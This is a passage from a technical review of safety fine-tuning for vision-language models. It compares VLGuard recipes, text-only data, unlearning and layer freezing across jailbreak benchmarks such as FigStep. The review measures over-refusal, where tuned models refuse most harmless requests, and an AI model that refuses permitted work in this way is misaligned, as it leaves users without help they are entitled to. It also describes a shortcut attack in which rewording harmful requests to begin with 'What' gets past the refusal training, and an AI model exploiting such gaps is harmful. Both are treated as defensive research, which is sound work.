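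| XSTest, harmless questions answered | 91.2 | 80.8 | 82.4 |

The FigStep result is stronger evidence than the two VLGuard rows because FigStep's images don't come from VLGuard's sources. A model could still reach zero by refusing every picture of a numbered list, so the control with harmless lists is needed to rule that out.

Mixed training reduced the model's helpfulness only modestly. The model refused about 10 percentage points more of XSTest's harmless questions, but it still answered more of them than its original backbone, Vicuna (74%). Its average on ScienceQA and VizWiz rose slightly, from 61.4 to 62.6. Three blinded raters compared answers to harmless requests before and after safety training, for three VLMs. They preferred the safety-tuned version between 42% and 55% of the time, which is close to an even split given only 30 requests per comparison.

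The other two VLMs gave similar results. LLaVA-1.5-13B fell from 92.9% on FigStep to 0% with both post-hoc and mixed training. MiniGPT-v2 fell from 93.6% to 2% with post-hoc training and to 0% with mixed training, but it still complied with 10% to 12% of the instructions about harmful images.

The protection did not extend to every kind of harm. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* tested the VLGuard version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and paired each prompt with an unrelated image. The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 57.7% to 50.3%. With an image optimized to cause harmful answers, the ASR was 70.4%.

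### Whether text-only safety data is enough

Text-only safety data is cheaper and much more plentiful than safety data with images. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with Safety LLaMA, a text-only set, and kept the same 5,000 ordinary examples. The model then refused every plain AdvBench request, but its attack success rate on FigStep was still 87%, compared with 90.4% before training.

On VLGuard's own test, the model complied with 85.1% of harmful requests that came with a harmless image. This result is more surprising because the harmful request is written out in the text, and the text-only training had taught the model to refuse such requests. Adding an image was apparently enough to undo that. This fits the earlier evidence that image vectors move the backbone's internal state away from the region where its refusals work.

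Ding, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, got a much better result on one model. Training on about 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless text examples cut LLaVA-1.5-13B's ASR on FigStep from 50% to 3.6%. The same approach cut InternVL2.5-8B's ASR only from 38.8% to 30.6% and left Qwen2-VL-7B's at 18.8%. It is hard to say why the LLaVA results disagree, because the two teams used different text data, model sizes and judges, and their starting figures for the same 13B model were 92.9% and 50%.

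Text-only data helped InternVL2.5-8B more on other tests, cutting the attack success rate from 15.6% to 2.5% on MM-SafetyBench and from 18.6% to 6.4% on JailBreaKV. But on SIUO, the share of safe answers fell from 24.9% to 20.6%. Each of the three models lost only one to two points on average across three benchmarks of visual skill.

I would use text-only data to supplement multimodal examples. It requires few resources and can help a lot with written requests, but its effect on image attacks varies too much between models to rely on without testing.

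### Training on both at once or one after the other

Lee and colleagues compared the two orders using VLMs built from Llama 2 Chat 7B with the filtered LLaVA data. They mixed VLGuard into the visual training of one version (joint) and trained another on VLGuard in a separate round afterwards (sequential). The first three columns of figures are percentages, where lower is better; the rest are visual scores, where higher is better.

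| Version | ASR, text | ASR, images | XSTest, harmless refused | MMBench | MME | SEED-Bench | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 54.4 | 96.2 | 19.6 | 65.3 | 61.2 | 67.1 | 64.5 |
| Joint | 44.8 | 3.1 | 21.2 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 64.5 |
| Sequential | 0.7 | 0.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 2.0 | 64.3 | 42.1 |

Joint training nearly eliminated harmful answers to requests with images and had almost no side effects, but it did little for text-only requests. The overall attack success rate on requests with images was 3.1%, although it was 39.5% on SIUO. Sequential training brought both rates below 1%, but the model then refused almost three quarters of the harmless questions in XSTest.

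Lee and colleagues attribute the weak text result to a conflict between the goals of visual training and safety training. A simpler explanation may be that every VLGuard example includes an image, while LLaVA's data also contains ordinary text conversations in which the assistant almost always answers. A model trained on both could learn to refuse mainly when there is an image. The choice of test also matters, because WildJailbreak, which dominates the text average, has prompts that are harder to refuse than the blunt AdvBench requests on which mixed training did well.

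The sequential result is weaker evidence about order than it seems, because the extra round used only VLGuard, without the 5,000 ordinary examples. Zong and colleagues had already found that this causes heavy over-refusal, with their VLGuard-only model failing to answer 58.4% of XSTest's harmless questions, against 19.2% with ordinary data added. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna, the sequential version refused 92.8% of these questions, compared with 27.3% for the original Vicuna. The over-refusal was therefore not simply a return to the behavior of the original chat model, although Llama 2 Chat had refused 68%.

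The table recomputes the visual averages from the three scores in each row, since the paper's printed averages (64.3, 64.1 and 42.3) don't quite match. The sequential model lost 22.4 points on average, and MME accounts for 88% of that. Without MME, the averages are 66.2, 66.2 and 62.2, so the sequential model lost four points. It is still useless to a customer who needs yes-or-no answers. The cause is probably refusals or a lost answer format. If so, the remedy is to include ordinary examples with short answers rather than repeat the visual training.

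Comparisons closer to the original recipes show no clear winner between mixing and post-hoc training. Neither was consistently safer in Zong and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B. When Ding and colleagues tried both on the 13B model, each reduced the success rate of FigStep attacks to zero. Post-hoc training preserved more of the model's accuracy on multi-image questions (45.0 against 37.4 for mixing, from 50.5 originally), and the two methods scored within a point of each other on the other two visual benchmarks. The choice can therefore rest on practical matters. A customer who has not yet fine-tuned a model can mix in the safety data and train only once, while post-hoc training also works on a model that has already been fine-tuned.

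### Higher costs on newer models

Zong and colleagues' "Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost" reports that LLaVA-1.5 became safer with almost no loss of helpfulness, but later models have often lost more.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* followed the post-hoc recipe with 3,000 VLGuard pairs and 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. On MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions about images, InternVL2-8B fell 17.0 points, from 59.9 to 42.9, though the paper gives the loss as 7.0. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 4.2 points, from 33.0 to 28.8, although the paper describes its helpfulness as maintained.

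The paper attributes the difference to the ordinary examples, which came from LLaVA's own training data and were therefore familiar to LLaVA but new to InternVL2. Many public visual datasets also have very short answers. When the researchers trained InternVL2-8B on another mixture, with 2,000 safety instructions and 4,467 ordinary ones, most of which had longer answers written by GPT-4V, it lost only 3.7 points. They also added noise to the training images and trained only the vision encoder, so the better data may not account for all of the improvement.

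Ding and colleagues found that post-hoc training on VLGuard lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's average score on three visual benchmarks by about 11 points, but lowered InternVL2.5-8B's by less than two. Over-refusal rose sharply in both models. On MSSBench, which pairs each request with either an image that makes it safe or one that makes it dangerous, accuracy in the safe situations fell from over 99% to about 64%. It is unclear whether these runs included the 5,000 ordinary examples. The paper lists them as part of VLGuard's recipe in one passage, but in another it puts the share of ordinary examples at 33%, which matches VLGuard alone.

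The worst results come from *SafeGRPO* (2025), which used VLGuard as a baseline on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that reasons in writing before it answers:

| Measure | Before | After VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep, safety rating out of 100 | 84.4 | 97.3 |
| MOSSBench, harmless requests refused (%) | 21.0 | 95.0 |
| ScienceQA | 91.9 | 5.6 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 60.0 | 20.1 |
| Average of five visual benchmarks | 78.0 | 16.9 |

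The model was already fairly safe, so there was little to gain, and it became close to unusable. Its score of 5.6 on multiple-choice questions is far below chance. *SafeGRPO* attributes the collapse partly to the model abandoning the answer format the benchmarks expect and partly to overfitting to the safety data. VLGuard's answers also contain no written reasoning, so training on them may teach a reasoning model to skip it. *DailySafe* describes its own VLGuard baseline as three passes over the full VLGuard set at a learning rate of 1e-5. If the training data contained nothing else, this version of the recipe is the most likely to cause over-refusal.

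Newer models can learn refusals with fewer side effects than this. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* trained Qwen3-VL-8B on a mixture that included refusals, mostly of requests to locate something in an image. Refusal of harmful questions on the Asimov-2.0 benchmark rose from 45.7% to 79.9%, and the model kept its ability to locate objects. Over-refusal also rose, but the paper calls the increase modest compared with a VLGuard-trained model, which refused 95% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench. These results and those in *SafeGRPO* come from different variants of Qwen3-VL, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data, but it does suggest the collapse was not inevitable.

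### How much safety data to add

Zong and colleagues tried 100, 200, 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000 safety samples while keeping the ordinary data constant. A small number was enough to improve refusal of plain harmful requests. Larger numbers helped the model resist the instruction to begin with "Absolutely, here's", and it continued to answer most harmless questions. The tests discussed here are all text-only, so they don't show how many images a model needs to resist something like FigStep. There is some evidence from a separate run, in which a model trained with 500 safety images, none of them about privacy, still refused every privacy-related request in VLGuard's harmful-image test.

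Adding more safety data does not always make a model safer. In *MLLM-Protector*, Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-7B on about 60,000 image-text safety pairs, about 20 times as many as VLGuard has. They took harmful questions from a text dataset, generated matching images, and kept the answers that the dataset labeled harmless. After training, average ASR on MM-SafetyBench's images of written words rose from 61.1% to 63.6%. Visual skill dropped by 12.8 points on GQA, a set of questions about photos, and by 11 points on MM-Vet. The contrast with VLGuard suggests that the content of the examples matters more than their number, at least once there are a few thousand.

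A customer copying the mixed recipe has to decide what to copy. LLaVA's 0.3% was about 2,000 images, but 0.3% of a customer's 10,000 examples is only 30. To make safety data a share s of the final set, a customer with N examples has to add sN/(1 − s). For N = 10,000 and batches of 128, the options look like this:

| What the customer copies | Safety pairs added | Share of final set | Average per batch |
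|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA's share | 30 | 0.3% | 0.4 |
| VLGuard's smallest test, 100 images | about 150 | 1.5% | 1.9 |
| A 10% share | 1,111 | 10% | 12.8 |
| All of VLGuard | about 3,000 | 23% | 29.5 |

With 30 pairs, most batches would contain no safety examples. With all of VLGuard, nearly a quarter of the training would be on safety data, and about 15% of all examples would be refusals.

None of these VLM studies separates the effect of the number of safety examples from the effect of their share of the training data. In Zong and colleagues' experiment, raising the number of safety images also raised their share, from roughly 3% of the pairs to 37.5%. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* varied the ratio of ordinary to safety data from 4:1 to 4:4 on InternVL2-8B. More safety data lowered the attack success rate and slightly reduced helpfulness, with little further change beyond 4:3. The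 experiment doesn't show what would happen at the same ratio with a tenth of the data.

There is some indirect evidence that the number of safety examples matters. The mixed and post-hoc versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B were trained on the same 3,000 pairs and ended up about equally safe, although the pairs made up 0.45% of the mixed version's training data and 37.5% of the post-hoc version's. If share were decisive, this 80-fold difference should have led to a difference in safety. But the post-hoc model was trained on the pairs three times and at the end of its training, both of which could have affected the result.

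Experiments on text models suggest that the share of safety examples in the training data matters, not just their number. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) kept 4,000 safety examples fixed and increased the ordinary data from 4,000 to 20,000 examples. The safety gains shrank, and so did the loss of general ability. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) varied both the size of the dataset and the proportion of ordinary data, and found that a larger proportion made models less safe at every dataset size. It used preference training, which teaches a model to favor one answer over another, so the finding may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning. *GR-SAP* (2026), which replays safety examples that the model itself generates, reports that safety alignment was retained when these examples made up 10% of a fixed total.

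The balance of safety and general examples also affects over-refusal. While developing *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a small Portuguese text model, the researchers raised the number of harmful seed requests from 50 to 465 and kept the number of general examples the same. General examples fell from about 49% of the training data to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled.

How much safety data to add depends partly on its quality. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety data into mathematics training for text models. With one source, a few examples sharply reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With a noisier source, safety got worse as the share of safety data grew.

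A customer with 10,000 examples should therefore tune the number of safety images. Trying about 100, 500 and 2,000 would cover the range Zong and colleagues tested, and the customer should check each resulting model on image attacks, harmless requests and their own task. The 0.3% share is a poor starting point because it would mean only 30 examples, well below anything tested on a VLM in these studies. The customer's 10,000 examples also don't replace the ordinary general-purpose data in the post-hoc recipe. If they are all invoice-reading tasks, for example, the model gets no practice answering other harmless questions.

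## Choosing safety examples that do not teach shortcuts or blanket refusal

A safety example doesn't show which feature of the request made refusing correct. The model may learn to refuse based on the topic, the opening word, the style of the image, or the mere presence of an image. If it does, it will refuse harmless requests that share the feature and answer harmful ones that lack it. Models fine-tuned on VLGuard seem to make some errors of both kinds.

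### Which parts of VLGuard matter

For *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, researchers changed one feature of VLGuard at a time and trained LLaVA models on each version, together with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. They swapped the images for random harmless ones, cut each refusal to a single sentence without an explanation, or removed the harmless questions and answers. They measured ASR by string matching. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent:

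| Training data | ASR, MM-SafetyBench | ASR, FigStep | XSTest, unsafe refused | XSTest, harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 96.37 | 100.0 | 75.5 | 92.0 |
| VLGuard + ordinary | 0.18 | 0.0 | 96.5 | 77.2 |
| Images swapped | 0.18 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| Explanations cut | 0.12 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 70.8 |
| Harmless pairs removed | 0.18 | 0.0 | 96.0 | 76.8 |
| VLGuard without the 5,000 ordinary examples | 0.05 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 52.0 |
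| Refused medical questions + ordinary | 5.60 | 0.2 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

None of the three changes made this model easier to attack. Three other LLaVA models gave similar results, with one large exception. LLaVA-NeXT with a Llama 3 backbone had an attack success rate of 38.4% on FigStep after training on the swapped images, compared with 0% after training on the original images. Harmful images in the training data may matter for some models.

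Dropping harmless examples because of this table would be a mistake. The version without VLGuard's harmless pairs still had 5,000 ordinary examples, and removing those made the model far less helpful. XSTest is also text-only, so it can't measure whether the harmless pairs prevent refusals of harmless pictures. Explanations seem worth keeping too, since without them the share of harmless questions that two of the four models answered fell by about 6 points.

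### Hidden alignment, or a habit of refusing

The training data for the last row of the table had no safety content. The researchers took 2,000 harmless conversations from LLaVA-Med, a biomedical dataset, and replaced one answer in each with a plain refusal. After training on these and the 5,000 ordinary examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused nearly every FigStep and MM-SafetyBench request. Three other models, including one from a different family, also ended up with ASRs below 4% on both tests.

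The researchers conclude that visual training had hidden the models' safety alignment rather than erased it. Refusals made up 28.6% of the new training data, so a model that could not recognize harmful requests should have refused roughly that share of all requests. Its attack success rate would have been near 70%, and its visual scores would have fallen by 15% to 20%. Instead, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused about 94% of the MM-SafetyBench requests, and its scores on VizWiz and ScienceQA barely changed. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 refused and then gave a relevant reason about illegal drugs, although the training data contained no reasons for refusing.

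This shows that the model refused selectively, but perhaps not on the basis of harm. Every ordinary example came from LLaVA's own training data and every refused question came from elsewhere, so the model could have learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. FigStep uses the same sentence with all 500 of its images, so a single learned response can lower its ASR from 100% to 0%. The tuned model's answers to harmless requests fit this explanation. It answered 99.9% of requests sampled from LLaVA's training data but only 88.4% of those from MMInstruct, a separate dataset, where the VLGuard version answered 99%. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the many image-description requests among the medical questions, which may also be right.

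Some alignment probably survived, and the two tests probably overestimate how much of it came back. The control with harmless lists would help settle this.

Another result in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* suggests that content matters more when refusals are a small share of the training data. The researchers added medical refusals to LLaVA-1.5-7B's full visual training data, equal to 2% or 5% of the original dataset. ASR stayed above 99% on FigStep and fell only to about 60% on MM-SafetyBench, even though the 2% version had about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as the short run that had worked. Zong and colleagues' mixed recipe reduced ASR on FigStep to 0% with VLGuard pairs that made up only 0.45% of the data. A customer who adds a little safety data to a large training run should therefore use examples about real harm.

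### When the opening word decides

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) counted the first words of VLGuard's questions. More than 80% of the harmless questions begin with "What". Only harmful questions begin with "Share", and "Can" is also a much more common first word among them. A model can therefore reduce its training loss by using only the first word.

To test whether models do this, the researchers took a LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on VLGuard with the mixed recipe and rewrote VLGuard's harmful test questions to begin with "What". ASR rose from near 0 to 29% with one rewritten version per question, passed 50% with three, and approached 90% with more. An attack counted as successful if any version worked. Paraphrases that did not begin with "What" remained ineffective. This comparison matters because the original LLaVA-1.5-7B also became easier to attack after the rewriting,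 with its ASR rising from 64% to 90% over three tries.

The shortcut also makes the tuned model refuse harmless questions. Rewriting these questions once to begin with "Share" raised its refusal rate from 4.5% to 91.8%, while the original model refused 0.4% with or without the rewrite. Masking the word "What" in a harmful question sharply raised the tuned model's probability of refusing.

The words that cause these failures depend on the dataset, so a list drawn from one safety set is little use for checking another. Chen and colleagues also tested a LLaVA model trained on SPA-VL, a larger safety set that gives a preferred and a rejected answer to each question. "Please" is rare in SPA-VL, and opening harmful requests with it raised ASR from about 12% to nearly 30% in one try. "What", which had helped attackers against the VLGuard model, raised this model's refusal rate on harmless questions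 from 39% to 79%.

These results weaken the idea that refusal training only brings out a model's existing ability to recognize harm. If that were all it did, changing "Share" to "What" should make little difference. Although accurate for the original wording, the VLGuard model's near-zero ASR was misleading about almost any other use.

### Unlearning instead of refusal labels

The alternative that Chen and colleagues propose is unlearning, which suppresses a model's harmful behavior without giving it refusals to copy. Both of their versions minimize

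loss on harmful data + γ · loss on harmless data

where γ sets the balance. The harmless part includes the ordinary fine-tuning loss, because the models often became unstable or collapsed without it.

One version, negative preference optimization (NPO), makes harmful data less probable. Let r be the probability that the model being trained assigns to a harmful item, divided by the probability that the starting model assigned to it. The loss for the item can be written as

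(2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

Here r is the harmful item's probability relative to its probability at the start of training, so it begins at 1. Training lowers r with a strength proportional to 2rᵝ/(1 + rᵝ), which also begins at 1. With the researchers' setting of β = 0.6, this factor falls to about 0.12 by the time the item is 100 times less probable. The weakening helps keep the method from damaging the rest of the model. In these experiments, the harmful items were VLGuard's harmful questions, without answers.

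The other version, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), changes the model's internal vectors. For a harmful item x, it minimizes

‖M(x) − c · v‖²

where M(x) is the model's internal state in layers 4 to 6, v is a random vector and c = 10. Harmful input then produces something close to noise in those layers. A matching term keeps the internal states for harmless input near their old values. RMU needs harmful answers as well as questions, so the researchers had the original LLaVA models produce them and used Llama 2 13B Chat to pick the worst.

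These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B, in percent. The visual average covers VQAv2, TextVQA, ScienceQA and VizWiz.

| Version | ASR, original wording | ASR, three "What" versions | Harmless refused | Harmless refused, "Share" version | Visual average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 90.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64.1 |
| Mixed VLGuard training | 0.2 | 55.0 | 4.5 | 91.8 | 64.3 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 12.9 | 2.5 | 11.7 | 63.3 |
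| RMU | 1.3 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 7.6 | 62.9 |

Unlearning largely removed the shortcut and lowered visual accuracy by about one point, but the unlearned models often gave irrelevant answers to harmful questions instead of refusing them. The VLGuard model refused 99.8% of the harmful questions in their original wording. The RMU model refused only 4.8% and gave irrelevant answers to 94%, while the NPO model refused 51% and gave irrelevant answers to 46%. An irrelevant answer keeps harmful information from the user but gives no reason, and someone with a legitimate request may not realize that the model has failed.

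It also makes the over-refusal figures harder to trust. They include only refusals, so they would not rise if the model gave an off-topic answer to a harmless but alarming question. The visual benchmarks would detect a general collapse, but they contain few such questions.

An easier remedy would be to rewrite VLGuard so that harmless and harmful questions start with the same words equally often. Chen and colleagues didn't include this among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of unlearning's advantage would remain. I would try balanced data first, because the model can still explain its refusals.

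### Over-refusal on recent models

*SafeGRPO* reported that Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on MOSSBench rose from 21% to 95%, and found an even higher rate for the 4B version. Other studies have also found large increases. In this table, the SaLAD figures are the share of harmless everyday requests that the model refused or otherwise failed to answer properly.

| Model | Harmless requests | Before VLGuard | After VLGuard | Source |
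|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | MOSSBench | 27.0% | 98.3% | *SafeGRPO* |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | MOSSBench | 21.0% | 95.0% | *SafeGRPO* |
| InternVL2.5-8B | MOSSBench | 5.7% | 87.3% | Ding and colleagues |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | SPA-VL | 14.7% | 68.7% | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | SaLAD | 6.0% | 45.5% | Lou and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SaLAD | 0.0% | 5.5% | Lou and colleagues |
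| InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | SaLAD | 2.5% | 4.5% | Lou and colleagues |

The LLaVA-1.5-7B row shows that the model fine-tuned on VLGuard refused more than two thirds of SPA-VL's harmless questions. VLGuard had seemed to have almost no downside for this model, which refused only 4.5% of the harmless questions in VLGuard's own test set, but those questions resemble the training data.

The extreme Qwen3-VL figures may partly reflect training settings. The *SafeGRPO* baseline used the same learning rate and number of passes as Zong and colleagues' post-hoc recipe, but batches of 8 instead of 128. If 8 was the total across all GPUs, the model took 16 times as many steps for the same amount of data. The extra steps could turn a mild tendency to refuse into a severe one.

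Ding and colleagues tested what triggers over-refusal by giving VLGuard-trained models the same harmless instructions as text alone, with the intended image, and with a plain white image. Qwen2-VL-7B refused 17.6%, 32.6% and 42.2% of them, respectively, and InternVL2.5-8B refused 38.0%, 42.5% and 48.7%. A blank image contains nothing harmful, so the models had partly learned to refuse because an image was present. InternVL2.5-8B also refused often without an image, so the presence of an image explains only part of its over-refusal.

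This kind of refusal can look like good judgment. After VLGuard training, InternVL2.5-8B handled 60.3% of MSSBench's dangerous cases correctly, up from 3%, but its accuracy on the safe ones fell from 99.7% to 63.3%. If a model refused at random, its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. For this model, the sum was about 103% before training and 124% after. The model got a little better at telling dangerous situations from safe ones, but the main change was that it refused more often.

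### Answers that explain the danger

VLGuard's refusals include explanations, but most open with an apology before the model has written anything about the image. Ding and colleagues kept VLGuard's images and harmful requests and had InternVL2.5-78B, a much larger model, write new answers that first analyze why the request is unsafe. Training InternVL2.5-8B on the new answers instead of the originals raised its accuracy on MSSBench's safe cases from 63.3% to 88.3%, and ASR on FigStep was still only 0.6%. But its accuracies on MSSBench's safe and unsafe cases added up to 123.8%, almost the same as before, so the model had become less quick to refuse without getting much better at telling safe cases from unsafe ones.

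The team also built a new dataset, Multi-Image Safety (MIS), with about 4,000 training examples. Each has two images and a question that connects them. The procedure was:

1. Extract harmful elements from existing safety datasets.
2. Have a language model write a harmful question about two objects, then replace their names with phrases such as "the object in the first image".
3. Generate a picture of each object.
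4. Filter the results with human experts and GPT-4o.
5. Have InternVL2.5-78B write an answer that describes both images, works out the danger and responds safely.

Training used these examples plus 500 ordinary ones, a combination the team calls MIRage. MIRage reduced InternVL2.5-8B's ASR on FigStep from 38.8% to 0.6% and raised its share of safe answers on SIUO from 24.9% to 71.3%. The average score on five general visual benchmarks rose slightly, from 60.5 to 61.3. Refusals on MOSSBench rose from 5.7% to 20.3%, far less than with VLGuard but still a real drawback. ASR on MM-SafetyBench fell to 0.5%, but that benchmark was one of the sources of harmful elements, so it isn't an independent test.

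A small change to the answers undid much of the benefit. When GPT-4o rewrote them to begin with "I'm sorry", leaving the images and questions unchanged, accuracy on MSSBench's safe cases fell from 87.7% to 43.7%, while accuracy on the dangerous cases rose from 40.0% to 72.7%. Checking how answers begin is therefore at least as important as checking how questions begin.

The benefit of the second image is less clear. InternVL2.5-8B reached 64.2% on SIUO when fine-tuned on VLGuard with the rewritten answers, so the answers alone account for most of the gain. MIRage did better on Qwen2-VL-7B (50.0% against 40.5%), about the same on LLaVA-OneVision-7B, and worse on MiniCPM-V 2.6 (38.3% against 49.7%). A customer who already has VLGuard could start by rewriting its answers.

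The improvement is also smaller on everyday dangers. Lou and colleagues found that MIS training raised accuracy on SaLAD's dangerous cases from 33.0% to 39.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.5% to 37.0% for InternVL2.5-8B-MPO, but lowered it from 32.0% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 Vision. The tuned models no longer refused outright, but they often failed to identify the risk.

Including written reasoning in safety data doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal either. In the *SafeGRPO* experiments, training on safety data with reasoning from *Think in Safety* still raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals on MOSSBench to 64%. Ding and colleagues added thought processes to VLGuard's original refusals and trained MiMo-VL-7B-RL, another reasoning model, on them. Its score on MMStar, a general visual benchmark, still fell from 69.8 to 49.1, but it fell only to 66.5 when the model was trained on the rewritten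 answers. Adding reasoning to a stock refusal seems to help much less than changing the answer.

*SafeGRPO* gets a better balance by rewarding the model for answering harmless requests. Its 3,000 examples, drawn largely from VLGuard and SPA-VL, carry separate safety labels for the image, the text and the combination. The model writes eight attempts at each, and the training software scores them by

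reward = format × (0.5 · labels + 0.5 · behavior)

The format term is 0 or 1. The behavior term is 1 only if the model judges the combination correctly and then refuses an unsafe request or answers a safe one. After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 20% of MOSSBench's requests, about the same as before, and its average on five visual benchmarks rose from 78.0 to 78.8. Both the labels and the training method differ from the VLGuard baseline, so it is hard to say which helped more. But many of the images are the same, so VLGuard's images were probably not the main cause of the collapse.

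### Tasks that end in coordinates

A customer may train a VLM to mark an object's location with a point or a box, for use by a robot or a program that clicks on a screen. Learning to refuse ordinary questions transfers poorly to such tasks. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* reports an experiment in which Qwen3-VL-8B was trained with safety data only in question-and-answer form. On one set of harmful requests, the model's refusal rate rose from 78.0% to 86.5% when the requests asked for text but fell from 9.7% to 1.8% when they asked for a location.

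The full training set has 3,068 examples. Only 120 are refusals, mostly of requests for a location, and another 1,548 are ordinary location tasks. The remaining 1,400 are harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, with answers generated by Qwen3-VL-8B itself. The researchers kept only answers in which the model did not refuse and found the right target. Including the model's own correct answers lets training add refusals while changing little else.

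With this set, refusal of harmful location requests rose from 9.7% to 96.5% on the test above. Refusal also rose from 4.9% to 68.9% on robot-safety requests, which involve a kind of harm the training data did not cover. Accuracy on ordinary pointing tasks stayed at about 65%, and refusals on MOSSBench rose from 15.3% to 24.7%.

The harmless examples must also match the form of the task. Refusals on MOSSBench reached 55% when the training data included no safety examples in question-and-answer form. When it included no harmless look-alikes, the model refused every harmless location request in a test about social bias. Pointing accuracy fell to 6.7% when no training examples contained coordinates.

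A customer also has to decide how the model should format a refusal for the software that receives it. A plain sentence is readable but may crash a program that expects coordinates. The researchers instead keep the usual format, putting the refusal in the text label and a tiny placeholder box, [0, 0, 1, 1], in the corner of the image. The software then has to recognize that box and stop, or it may click or reach for the corner.

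### Checks for a safety set

Most of these problems are detectable before training. A customer can start by counting how many requests with each opening word lead to a refusal and how many to an answer. The counts give the accuracy of guessing the outcome from the first word alone:

(1/N) · Σ max(refused, answered)

where the sum runs over all opening words and N is the number of examples. Suppose a set has 2,000 refusals and 1,000 answers, and "What" opens 800 of the answers and 200 of the refusals. Guessing "answer" after "What" and "refuse" otherwise is right 2,600 times out of 3,000, or 87%, compared with 67% for always guessing "refuse". A gap that large calls for rewriting some of the questions. Rare words inflate the figure, so it is better to choose the guesses on one half of the data and score them on the other.

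The same test works for other features, such as the length of the request, the dataset an image came from, or whether the image contains writing. The customer should also count how many safe answers open with the same apology.

The set also needs harmless examples that match its harmful ones. Each important kind of image should appear with both a harmful and a harmless request, and each attack format should also appear with harmless content, such as a numbered list of recipes. If answers in the task end in coordinates or a single label, some of the answers in these pairs should too. A few hundred pairs should be held out of training for testing.

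After a trial run, four quick tests can show whether the model has learned a shortcut:

1. Rewrite harmful test requests to open with words that usually led to an answer in training. Include paraphrases without those words as a control, and use the same number of tries for both.
2. Rewrite harmless requests to open with words that usually led to a refusal.
3. Give the model harmless instructions with the intended image, a blank image and no image, and compare the refusal rates.
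4. Sort a sample of answers by hand into refusals, useful warnings, ordinary help and irrelevant text, for both harmful and harmless requests.

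## Freezing or regularizing the language backbone

To preserve a model's refusals of harmful requests, a trainer can limit how far fine-tuning moves the model from its starting point. One way is to freeze some of the weights so that they can't change. Another is to regularize the training by adding a penalty to the loss that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Several of these methods add no safety examples to the customer's data, but they can only preserve refusals that the starting model already has.

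### What each frozen part protects

Freezing the vision encoder is standard practice but does little to preserve refusals. Lee and colleagues kept the encoder of their Llama 2 VLM frozen, training first the projector and then the projector and backbone together, and the model still lost much of its text safety.

Freezing the whole backbone and training only the projector guarantees that the model's answers to text-only requests stay the same, because those requests don't pass through the projector. Answers to requests with images can still change, because the retrained projector produces different vectors for the same image.

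Freezing the language backbone limits a VLM's visual skill. Developers of early VLMs kept it frozen to retain its language abilities, but according to Lee and colleagues, these models struggled to reach the best multimodal performance, and later developers unfroze some or all of the backbone. Lee and colleagues don't quantify the difference. A customer's VLM can already read images, so it has less to learn than a VLM still being built, and training only the projector is a first experiment that takes little compute.

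LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, but the addition it learns changes the behavior of every layer that has one. To freeze a layer fully, the trainer has to leave it without an addition. A vendor's statement that "the base model stayed frozen" may therefore mean only that the vendor used LoRA.

### Freezing the safety layers

Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) freezes only a band of layers in the middle of the backbone. It comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, which identified these safety layers in text models. The search has two steps:

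1. Give the model pairs of requests, some with two normal requests and some with one normal and one malicious, and compare each pair's internal vectors layer by layer. The band starts roughly where the mixed pairs become clearly less similar than the normal pairs.
2. Multiply the weights in a candidate band by a constant and count how many harmless requests the model now refuses. Adjust the edges of the band to find where this scaling affects refusals most.

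Fine-tuning then runs as usual with the weights in the band of layers fixed. In Llama 2 Chat 7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the band is layers 6 to 14. Lee and colleagues froze those layers while building their VLM, and also tried freezing the layers below or above them. All figures are percentages. Higher is better for the visual average, and lower is better for the rest.

| Frozen layers | Visual average | ASR, images | ASR, text | XSTest, harmless refused |
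|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 97.3 | 58.6 | 25.1 |
| 0–5 | 65.1 | 98.4 | 65.3 | 21.3 |
| 6–14 | 65.2 | 91.5 | 41.3 | 27.4 |
| 15–31 | 48.3 | 97.9 | 61.6 | 26.1 |

The attack success rate (ASR) on text requests rose from Llama 2 Chat's 10.4%, but freezing layers 6 to 14 prevented about a third of the increase without reducing visual skill. Freezing either of the other bands of layers made the model slightly less safe on text requests than freezing nothing. Freezing the upper layers also lowered visual skill by 16 points, though that band covers more than half the backbone.

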